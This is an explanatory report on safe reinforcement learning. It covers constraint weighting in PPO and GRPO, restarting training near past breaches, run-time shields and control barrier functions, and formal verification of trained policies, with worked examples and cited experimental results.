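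When there are many rules, normalising can leave the main reward with very little weight. Suppose *a*<sub>0</sub> is 0 and the agent is struggling with five rules, each with *z*<sub>k</sub> at 2. Each rule then has a weight of 0.195, which leaves 0.026 for the main reward, so training mostly rewards the agent for obeying the rules and very little for heading towards its goal. This helps explain why the game character in the earlier example learned to obey all five rules but never reached its goal.

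The remedy is the sixth rule described earlier, which makes success a constraint too. While the agent falls short on success, the weight on success rises like any other constraint's. If the success constraint's *z* is also 2, its weight is 0.163 and the main reward's weight drops to 0.022.

The success constraint gives the agent a signal only when it reaches the goal, which may be rare early in training. The main reward also includes small amounts for getting closer, so Roy and colleagues multiply it by either its own weight or the success constraint's, whichever is larger. In the example, this raises the multiplier from 0.022 to 0.163. Once the agent meets all its rules and their weights fall, the main reward's own weight is used again.

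On average over five training runs, the agent improved at the main task much faster with the borrowed weight than with the success constraint alone. The method also worked in a much larger game world with buildings, tunnels and uneven ground, where the agent had four rules and a required success rate of 80%, and needed up to 50 million steps.

The success constraint works partly by letting the agent break the other rules for a while. An agent that already obeys every rule can be hard to improve at the task unless it first breaks some of them. Breaking rules during training does no harm in a video game, but it would be a poor way to train a robot among people.

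### Weights that depend on the group

Constraints cause a different problem in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point. The method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes above-average attempts more likely.

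The obvious way to add a constraint is to subtract its weighted cost from the reward and then standardise the result. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cost's influence then depends on how much it varies within the group, as well as on its weight. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.25 and collisions have a weight of 0.75. In a group of ten attempts, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and one attempt collides, so the collision cost has a standard deviation of 0.3. Measured in standard deviations, the reward's influence is proportional to 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the collision cost's to 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, so collisions count for slightly less than the reward despite having three times the weight.

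Raising the collision multiplier also tends to widen the spread of the combined score. GRPO divides the score by that spread, so the reward signal also gets weaker. Girgis and colleagues avoid both effects by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them, which makes the influences in the example 0.25 and 0.75.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this fix does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, which would also give a rare collision little influence. The main argument for the fix is that it works better in practice. The threshold keeps its meaning because the multipliers still respond to the actual rate of breaches.

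The first comparison of the two versions used a small grid where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a permitted breach rate of 1% for each requirement. Combining first pushed both breach rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. Standardising first let the rates rise towards the permitted 1% and gave more consistent results across five runs.

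A harder test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a car. Its main reward covered progress and comfort, among other things. Training aimed for 99% compliance with each of three rules, and the table gives the percentage of real test scenes in which the car complied:

| Training | No collision at fault | Stayed on drivable area | Drove in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
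| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 |
| GRPO with fixed, equal weights | 90.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 |
| GRPO with multipliers, combined first | 95.5 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| GRPO with multipliers, standardised first | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6 | 89.1 | 99.4 |

The car did worse on all three rules after training with fixed weights, although it made more progress along its route. Multipliers reversed this, but only one figure in the table reaches 99%. PPO with multipliers did better than the new method on two of the three rules. The new method's figures fell to 85.3, 83.0 and 89.7 in a second set of scenes, which were synthetic, deliberately difficult, and designed to test whether the car could correct itself. A threshold applies only to the scenes used in training.

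Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems. The main reward was for short answers, while correctness and two formatting rules were constraints. With a model of 7 billion parameters, answers were about 120 tokens (word fragments) long when combining came first, and 73.1% were correct. When standardising came first, answers were about 257 tokens long and 88.7% were correct. PPO with multipliers was slightly more accurate, at 89.1%, but its answers were longer.

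### Updates that improve both aims

A multiplier that is still too small can produce updates that make the agent less safe. Imagine a policy with two adjustable parameters. The return rises fastest if training changes them in the direction (1, 0), and the risk of a breach falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The Lagrangian policy update follows

$$(1,\,0)+\lambda\,(-0.6,\,0.8)$$

For a small step, this update lowers the risk only if λ is above 0.6, and raises the return only if λ is below about 1.67. Early in training, λ might be 0.1, in which case the update increases the risk.

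Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, take one direction that raises the return and one that lowers the risk, and remove from each the part that works against the other. For example, (1, 0) becomes (0.64, 0.48) and (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). The update is a weighted average of the two results, here (0.32, 0.64), which raises the return and lowers the risk. If the original directions are almost exactly opposite, very little is left of either, and the method only lowers the risk.

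The method gives each state a risk score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if the policy will never break the constraint from that state. In the simplest version, for a policy that doesn't choose at random, the score is γ<sup>N</sup>, where γ is the discount factor and *N* is the number of steps until the first breach. If γ is 0.99, a breach 10 steps away gives a score of 0.90 and one 100 steps away gives 0.37. The score therefore warns the agent before a breach, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 only registers the breach itself.

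Hao and colleagues prove that when the two aims conflict, each update increases the return and reduces the average risk. They also prove that, within a finite number of updates, the risk gets close to the lowest level the policy network can achieve and stays there. The proofs assume sufficiently small steps, some conditions on how smoothly return and risk change, and exact knowledge of which directions increase return and reduce risk. In practice the algorithm estimates these directions from sampled episodes. The lowest achievable risk may also be above zero, so the policy could still break the rule even if all the assumptions held.

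One test was a car braking in front of an obstacle, a problem simple enough to have a known optimum. The new method stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, and its average score on the task objective, which was to be minimised, was 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but its average was 39.44% above the optimum. PPO with a multiplier failed to stop in time from at least one position.

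The other tests were four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals. In CarGoal, the new method had a violation rate of 0.48%, compared with 46.89% for CPO and 48.47% for PPO with a multiplier, and it earned a higher return than either. In RacecarGoal, it had a lower violation rate than CPO (4.49% compared with 26.12%) but also a lower return (13.86 compared with 17.70).

Some of this gap arises because CPO and PPO with a multiplier are designed only to keep an average cost within a threshold, while the new method keeps reducing risk. The new method also has no threshold to set, so it suits "never hit anything" better than "look at the marker 90% of the time".

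### Restarting near past breaches

ε-retrain, the method that Marzari and colleagues tested on the running robots, changes where training episodes begin, so that the agent gets more practice near its past breaches.

Whenever an action incurs a cost, the algorithm takes the state just before it, when the agent could still have acted differently. It turns each number in that state into a short interval, 0.01 wide for the running robots. The intervals form a box that Marzari and colleagues call a retrain area, which has 18 dimensions for HalfCheetah.

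The algorithm then looks for a similar area among those it has already stored. Two areas are similar if, for every number in the state, the ends of the two intervals differ by no more than 0.03. If a joint angle has the interval 0.40 to 0.41 in one area and 0.42 to 0.43 in the other, and the other intervals are as close, the algorithm merges the areas, and the joint's interval becomes 0.40 to 0.43. Merging keeps the list to at most 500 areas and stops one common kind of breach from filling it.

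When an episode ends, the next one starts in a stored area with probability ε and at an ordinary starting position otherwise. This probability begins at 1 and falls steadily over the first three quarters of training. Marzari and colleagues describe it as falling towards zero, but in the settings they list as best it stops at 0.5, so about half of the episodes in the last quarter of training still begin near a past breach.

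The method requires a simulator that can put the agent into any state. That is easy in software, but nobody can place a real robot in mid-stride at 3 metres per second. The method also assumes that states close to a bad one are risky too.

### What the improvement theorem covers

Marzari and colleagues prove that ε-retrain keeps a guarantee that researchers had already established for TRPO. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the return of the new policy using states that the old policy visited. The guarantee limits the error in this estimate to

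$$\frac{4\alpha^{2}\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

Here α is an upper limit on the probability that the old and new policies choose different actions in the same state, and *k* is the most any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average. If the estimated improvement is larger than the possible error, the true return must go up. ε-retrain replaces *k* with a mixture of *k* and a similar number for episodes that start in the retrain areas. The second number can't be larger than *k*, so the limit on the error is at least as tight.

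The theorem is about return, so a breach counts only through whatever penalty the reward contains. If that penalty is too small, a policy can improve its return by speeding more. The return is also an average over both kinds of starting point. With ε at 0.5, an update that gains 10 points from the retrain areas and loses 4 from ordinary starts counts as an improvement of 3, although the robot will presumably begin from ordinary starts once it is in use.

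The bound is also loose. With γ at 0.99, *k* at 1 and α at 0.1, the possible error is 396 points, so the guarantee can't rule out a loss from an update with an estimated gain of 50. Marzari and colleagues note that the theory does not hold for most practical deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. The case for ε-retrain therefore depends on its experiments.

### Fewer breaches during training

Marzari and colleagues also added ε-retrain to PPO and TRPO with Lagrange multipliers, again with 50 runs per method, far more than the 3 to 10 they describe as typical. They measured the fraction of training steps at which agents were violating the constraint. On the two speed-limited running tasks, with a threshold of 25, the averages were:

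| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.04 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.25 | 0 |

The zeros probably mean that the average cost per episode stayed within 25 throughout training, or very nearly so. They can't mean that the robot never exceeded the speed limit, because ε-retrain has nothing to store until a breach occurs. Each figure is based on 50 runs, so the fall from 0.57 to 0.04 is unlikely to be due to luck.

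The multiplier started at 0.001, so at first it barely penalised speeding, which helps explain the high figures for the plain versions. ε-retrain helped much less with a wheeled robot avoiding obstacles, where the fraction fell from 0.46 to 0.44 with PPO and from 0.64 to 0.56 with TRPO. On a power network, the fraction rose.

Every method met its threshold by the end of training, and the plain Lagrangian versions earned more return on the running tasks. Marzari and colleagues suggest that breaking the constraint early let those agents explore more and find better ways to run. A designer who trains in simulation and cares only about the finished policy might therefore prefer the plain version. The case for ε-retrain on these tasks is strongest when breaking the constraint during training matters, but in those situations it is often impossible to reset the agent to a chosen state, as the method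 requires.

### What kind of guarantee training gives

A multiplier responds to measured cost, which can be wrong. Marzari and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per round of training, which is 20 full episodes for a running robot. Suppose a policy speeds for all 1,000 steps of one episode in 20, on average, and never speeds in the others. Its true average cost is 50, twice the threshold, but there is a 36% chance that a batch of 20 episodes contains no speeding, in which case the multiplier falls when it should rise.

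The policy can also behave differently after training. Ramanujam and colleagues compared costs in the last round of training with costs in ten test episodes, looking for differences of more than both 100 and 30%. They found them for two algorithms on compressor maintenance and for SAC with a multiplier on the power-station problem, even though that problem had no random element.

Training with these methods therefore gives statistical evidence about average breaches under conditions like those of training. It doesn't guarantee that any single episode will be free of breaches, and the algorithms' proofs apply to idealised updates rather than the trained network. A designer can strengthen the evidence by fixing the final policy and measuring its breaches over many new episodes, but training alone can't ensure that a preference holds at every step.

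## How can forbidden actions be blocked at run time?

A designer can put a separate program, called a shield, between the agent and its environment. The shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that could lead to a breach of a preference. Unlike training alone, a shield can ensure that the preference holds at every step, even while the agent is still learning. The shield needs an accurate enough model of the environment, and it may reduce the agent's reward.

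### Looking far enough ahead

Suppose an agent drives a vehicle with a speed limit of 3. On each stretch of flat road, the agent can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. The road ahead goes down a hill two stretches long, which is so steep that each stretch adds 1 to the speed even if the agent brakes.

A vehicle that reaches the crest at speed 3 is legal and already certain to break the limit. One that arrives at speed 2 will be at 3 halfway down and 4 at the bottom. Working back from the bottom gives the highest speed at each point from which the agent can still obey:

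| Point on the road | Highest legal speed | Highest speed from which the agent can still obey |
|---|---|---|
| Two stretches before the crest | 3 | 3 |
| One stretch before the crest | 3 | 2 |
| Crest | 3 | 1 |
| Halfway down | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom | 3 | 3 |

At speed 3, two stretches before the crest, the agent must start braking at once. If it holds its speed for one stretch and then brakes continuously, its speeds at the next four points are 3, 2, 3 and 4. A program that checked only three stretches ahead would miss the problem, which appears at the fourth point.

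### Building the shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training begins. The designer supplies a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action, without probabilities. The method converts the rule into an automaton.

The method combines the model and the rule into a game. At each turn, the environment does something the model allows and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the run ever breaks the rule. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can ensure that it never loses, whatever the environment does.

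*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find this region. The algorithm starts with the set of states that break the rule. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the run into that set, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until no more states can be added. The states outside the final set are the winning region. On the road, the first pass adds speed 3 at the crest and halfway down, the second adds speed 2 at the crest, and the third adds speed 3 one stretch earlier. The shield then allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

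Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

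Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a breach in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. A vaguer model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. When the agent is one stretch before the crest at speed 2, the list contains only braking. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so if the agent tries to accelerate at that point, the shield makes it brake instead.

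A preemptive shield lets the agent choose the action, but the learning algorithm has to handle a changing list of available actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can do this. A post-posed shield is easier to add and works even with an agent that is already trained.

However, a post-posed shield has to choose a replacement for each action it blocks. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing shields commonly use a random safe action or a fixed fallback, regardless of later reward. Their shield simulates the safe options before choosing one. In grid worlds, looking only a short way ahead could be enough to find the best path. Alshiekh and colleagues instead have the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

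The researchers tested this in a grid of 15 by 9 squares, where a robot had to visit two coloured regions in order while another robot circled the centre. The learning robot was rewarded for completing the visits and penalised for hitting a wall or the other robot. Computing the shield from a precise model of the grid took 0.6 seconds. The researchers compared unshielded agents with shielded agents that ranked one or three actions, with and without a penalty for each correction.

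Only the unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. But only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path, while the others learned a worse one. Since the shield had a precise model, the experiment provides evidence about how shields affect learning, but little about how well they work with a faulty model.

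### What an agent learns from a correction

A post-posed shield can lead the agent to credit the wrong action with a reward. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate towards the crest, the shield brakes instead, and the rest of the episode earns 10 points. If the learning algorithm credits those points to accelerating, the agent learns to value accelerating there at 10. This does no harm in that state while the shield is on, because accelerating there always results in braking, but the agent would speed if the shield were removed. A neural network may also generalise the mistaken value to similar states where the shield doesn't intervene.

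Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield took. The agent then learns that braking is worth 10, which is true with or without the shield. It learns nothing about accelerating, so it may keep proposing to accelerate.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the remedy suits some algorithms better than others. PPO is designed to learn from actions its current policy chose, and the shield's action isn't one of them. Algorithms that learn from stored past experience, such as deep Q-learning, can use actions from any source.

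Another option is to penalise the agent whenever the shield intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues found that this improved training on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), but in the grid experiment the penalised agents ended up with a worse path, so a designer would have to try both. With either method, the shield should stay on after training, because Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a penalty does not guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy.

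### Projection onto a safe set

Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can build shields for models with billions of states, but dividing each of the 18 numbers in HalfCheetah's state into ten ranges would give 10¹⁸. For robots like this, designers often use methods that work directly with continuous actions.

One such method, *projection*, replaces an unsafe action *a* with the closest safe one:

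$$a_{\text{safe}}=\underset{\hat a\,\in\,A_{\text{safe}}(s)}{\arg\min}\;\|\hat a-a\|^{2}$$

Here *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) contains the actions after which some policy can still obey the rule at every later step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this set is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents, so there is always exactly one closest safe action.

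The earlier cart has a speed limit of 2 metres per second, travels on a flat road and chooses its acceleration ten times a second. At 1.95 metres per second, it can safely accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. If the agent proposes 0.6 or 0.9, projection replaces either with 0.5 and the reward is the same, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 0.6 was closer to the safe limit. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which is 0.1 for the first proposal and 0.4 for the second.

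The effect of aliasing depends on where the projection is applied. If it is the last layer of the policy network, the network is trained using how the return changes with the proposed action. Moving from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the return, because both are projected to the same safe action, so the network gets no signal to improve. If the projection is part of the environment, a second network learns to estimate the return. Its estimates only approximate this flat region, so they may still give the policy network a signal. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage when the projection was in the policy network, but that with suitable remedies this arrangement could match or beat the other.

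### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is one way to define the safe set. The designer chooses a function *h* that is zero or positive in permitted states and negative elsewhere. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard condition on an action *u* in state *x*, in a form with a constant α above zero:

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\left(f(x)+B(x)u\right)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

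The term *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u* is the rate at which the state changes, so the left side is the rate at which *h* changes. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero. A filter that always picks the permitted action closest to the agent's proposal keeps the system within the safe set if the system starts there. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, includes the example of a robot that must walk across stepping stones.

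For the cart, *h* can be 2 − *v*, where *v* is the speed. If *a* is the acceleration, the condition becomes

$$a\le\alpha(2-v)$$

With α = 1, the cart may accelerate at 0.5 when its speed is 1.5, at 0.1 when its speed is 1.9, and not at all at 2.

This proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If α is 20 and the cart is moving at 1.95 metres per second, the condition allows an acceleration of 1. If the controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, holding that acceleration until the next action would take the cart to 2.05. Disturbances also weaken the result. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under certain conditions, a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. If wind can add 0.1 to the cart's acceleration and α is 1, the cart's speed can rise to 2.1.

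The condition can also be impossible to meet. Suppose a hill accelerates the cart at 3 metres per second squared and the cart's brakes can reduce that by only 2. At the speed limit, the condition requires an acceleration of zero or less, but the cart's acceleration can't go below 1. The designer needs a different *h* that accounts for the distance to the hill. Krasowski and colleagues say a suitable function is not easy to find, especially with moving obstacles. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify regions where safety doesn't conflict with the motors' limits, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

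### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as its model allows. If each stretch of the hill actually adds 2 to the speed, a vehicle that the shield lets over the crest at speed 1 will reach 5 at the bottom. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment does something outside the model, the agent counts as having won the game and the guarantee no longer applies. Krasowski and colleagues allow the model to be simpler than reality as long as it includes all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system.

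A designer can be cautious by assuming a steeper hill. But if the designer assumes that each stretch may add 2 to the speed, no moving vehicle can cross the crest and stay within the limit. The shield would have to stop the vehicle before the hill, and if the vehicle started one stretch away at speed 2, no safe action would exist.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often do this by excluding from the requirement collisions that other road users cause and the agent can't avoid. That may be reasonable, but the guarantee then no longer means that the vehicle never crashes.

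The rule must also be correct, because a shield enforces a mistaken rule just as strictly. A shield doesn't make the agent do its task, either. Könighofer and colleagues explain that it can at most keep the agent out of states where success has become impossible, such as when a drone has too little battery to reach its destination.

If some risk is unavoidable, the designer can set a limit on it. A probabilistic shield allows an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of a breach within a set number of steps does not exceed a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues show that the total risk can still exceed that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% over four steps, and at each step the agent can take either a safe action or one with a 10% risk. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always play safe afterwards. An agent that takes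 it four times has a 34% chance of a breach.

### What a shield costs

Könighofer and colleagues tested how shielding affects reward on a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and tolerated a risk of 0, 3% or 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, where the risk of a crash was relatively high. With the zero-risk shield, it flew all the way around the building and ended up with a lower reward. The other two shields left the path between the buildings open, and agents trained with them learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the one allowed no risk.

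A shield can therefore help an agent learn by keeping it from wasting time on bad options, but it can also rule out the best route. Alshiekh and colleagues show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with a shield, provided that the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule and the agent can observe the shield's state. The algorithm converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may not be the best policy overall. For HalfCheetah, the best allowed policy would be to run at the limit.

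*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives a condition under which an agent under supervision can still learn the best policy for the original problem. The rule restricting the agent's actions must *cover* the environment, which means that for every state and action, there is some permitted way to reach that state and then take that action.

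In a 4-by-4 grid, the rule "never move right twice in a row" meets this condition. An agent that has just moved right along the top row can't move right again, but it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. The rule "move right only immediately after moving down" does not meet it, because no downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right there.

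A ban on one action in one state always fails Chen's test, since the agent never tries that action there. The speed-limit shield on the hill therefore fails. A ban that fails the test may still leave the agent's reward unchanged, because the best policy might not use the banned action. If a rule passes, the learned policy may still break it, because the best policy for the original problem may include two right moves in a row. The supervisor therefore has to stay on. Applying the test requires a known environment with no randomness.

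### Shields without an exact model

Several recent methods reduce the work of building a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically from a grid-world simulator and computes a list of permitted actions for each step. However, any difference between the simulator and the real world remains in the model.

Brorholt and Galesloot (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Their method estimates the probabilities while the agent explores. The shield may be cautious at first, and it adapts as the estimates improve. However, the convergence argument by Alshiekh and colleagues requires the shield's corrections to stay fixed, so it does not cover a shield that changes during training.

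A shield can be unsafe if it relies on simple estimates from little data. If a robot slips 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that it never slips in 20 attempts, and a shield based on the observed frequency would treat slipping as impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns a model which allows for this uncertainty and comes with a statistical guarantee. The method still requires knowing either which outcomes are possible or the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have. If that minimum is 1%, an outcome that never occurs in 1,000 attempts is almost certainly impossible, but without a minimum it could just be rare.

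Other shields do not need a complete model, but they check only one or a few steps ahead, which is too few for the hill. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to whole courses of action, called options, such as driving to the next junction. A neural network learns from one-step safety signals to estimate the probability that an option will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, the method made training considerably safer than the one-step version did and performed the task equally well. But its safety depends on the network's estimates, which are likely to be least reliable in situations the agent has rarely met.

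## How can a trained policy be proved to obey?

A designer can use formal verification to prove that a trained policy obeys a rule. This means calculating which outputs the policy's network can produce over a whole region of states, including states that no test has reached. So far, it works mainly for small networks and for one decision at a time.

### What test episodes leave open

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 test episodes without a fall. A robot that falls in 0.3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the tests show only that the robot's true fall rate is probably below 0.3%.

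Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that showing a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. A company that can accept at most one crash in 100 million miles would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles.

Researchers trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, a typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would miss this fault 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, which is more than the training took.

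Testers can find failures much faster if they choose the starting positions. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of each agent and used it to pick dangerous starting positions. The median search then took 33 episodes to find a fall. However, this works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that the agent has none. When states are continuous, testers can't try them all, because there are infinitely many between any two.

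### Passing intervals through a network

Verification uses the input-output form of a rule, such as the cart's "if the speed is between 1.9 and 2, don't accelerate". Let *x* = 10(*v* − 1.9), so that *x* runs from 0 to 1 over this region. Suppose training has produced a tiny network with two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the acceleration *a* as its output:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x),\qquad a=h_1-h_2-0.3$$

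The two hidden units always cancel, so the cart brakes at 0.3 metres per second squared throughout the region and obeys the rule.

A simple verifier works through the network one layer at a time and keeps only the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. It subtracts one interval from another like this:

$$[p,q]-[r,s]=[p-s,\;q-r]$$

Both hidden units range from 0 to 1, so the verifier calculates that *h*₁ − *h*₂ lies between −1 and 1. The true value is always 0 because both units depend on the same *x* and are always equal, but the formula pairs the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other. The calculated range for the acceleration is −1.3 to 0.7, which includes values above zero, so the verifier can't yet tell whether the cart obeys.

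It therefore splits the region and repeats the calculation on each piece:

| Width of each piece | Calculated range of *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Calculated range of *a* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1.3 to 0.7 | unclear |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 0.2 | unclear |
| 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.55 to −0.05 | rule proved |

Halving the width of a piece halves the error in its calculated range. After checking four pieces, the verifier has proved the rule for every speed in the region. The calculated range is never too narrow, so over-estimation can delay a proof but can't produce a false one.

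If the whole calculated range for a piece is forbidden, every state in that piece breaks the rule. If only part of the range is forbidden, the verifier splits the piece again.

The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of a robot's 22 inputs into four would give about 18 trillion pieces. Practical tools split only where they need to, and many also keep linear formulas that relate each unit to the inputs. In the cart's network, such formulas would cancel *h*₁ against *h*₂ without any splitting. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that the work can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

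The same is true of the main alternative, in which a solver treats the network and the forbidden output as a set of logical constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. If it finds one, that input is a specific state in which the policy breaks the rule, which the designer can use for debugging.

### From yes or no to a violation rate

A yes-or-no answer treats a policy that breaks a rule in a tiny part of a region the same as one that breaks it almost everywhere. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) make this point about comparing two networks that both fail, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. The violation rate, the share of the region where the policy breaks the rule, distinguishes the two.

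A verifier can calculate this rate by splitting the region until the policy either obeys the rule everywhere in a piece or breaks it everywhere, and then adding up the sizes of the pieces where it breaks the rule. For the earlier cart, which wrongly accelerates between 1.9 and 1.91 metres per second, one piece will always contain the boundary at 1.91 and remain undecided, however often the verifier halves the region. After ten halvings, that piece is about 0.1% of the region, so the rate must be between 9.96% and 10.06%.

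The boundary is a single point with one input, but with 22 inputs it is a surface that can run through an enormous number of pieces. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. In *Enumerating Safe Regions*, exact counts took 196 and 234 minutes for two networks that each had only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, or roughly 1,200 weights.

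The method that paper proposes, ε-ProVe, replaces the calculated range with a sample. It draws *n* random states from a piece and runs the network on each. If fewer than a share *R* of the states in the piece obeyed the rule, the chance that all *n* samples obeyed would be below *R*ⁿ. A clean sample therefore shows that at least a share *R* obeys, with confidence

$$1-R^{n}$$

For example, 920 clean samples give 99% confidence that at least 99.5% of the piece obeys. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per piece, enough for 99.9% confidence in up to 10,000 pieces at once. On the two small networks, ε-ProVe took less than half a second and estimated that 78.5% and 43.7% of the region was safe, compared with exact figures of 79.1% and 44.5%. It also handled robot-navigation networks with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, the slower of which took about a minute.

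This is testing again, so up to 0.5% of a piece that passes may still break the rule. But each sample takes a single calculation instead of a simulated episode, and the designer can choose to test a dangerous region instead of waiting for the agent to reach it.

Precise estimates can still take a lot of computation. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) consider checking whether a rate is below 10%, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. The most direct sampling method needs over 55 million samples, which take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for one large image-recognition network. To reduce the number of samples, their method adjusts its precision as it runs. It only needs to run the network, so the network's internal design doesn't matter.

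Sampling is also fast enough to use during training. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues estimated the violation rate around risky states and subtracted it from the reward. Unlike a penalty of 0 or 1, this penalizes a robot near a wall more if its policy would drive forward from most nearby positions than if it would do so from only a few.

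### Three regions near past collisions

Marzari and colleagues used verification to check the wheeled robots they had trained with and without ε-retrain, the method that restarts some episodes near past breaches. They chose three regions of states that ε-retrain had stored because they came just before collisions. The rule for each region forbade the robot from moving or turning fast enough to collide. The table gives the share of each region in which the finished policies broke the rule, averaged over all training runs:

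| Policy | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% | 0.017% | 0.59% |
| PPO with ε-retrain | 0.007% | 0.011% | 0.22% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.013% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.006% | 0% | 0.012% |
| TRPO | 0.015% | 0.69% | 0.8% |
| TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.014% | 0.67% | 1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.00005% | 0.012% | 0.58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.0004% | 0.007% | 0.46% |

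ε-retrain lowered the rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. It raised the rate for TRPO in region 3, from 0.8% to 1%, and for TRPO-Lagrangian in region 1, where the rate was eight times higher but still tiny. The gains were consistent for PPO, while two of TRPO's three differences were too small to mean much.

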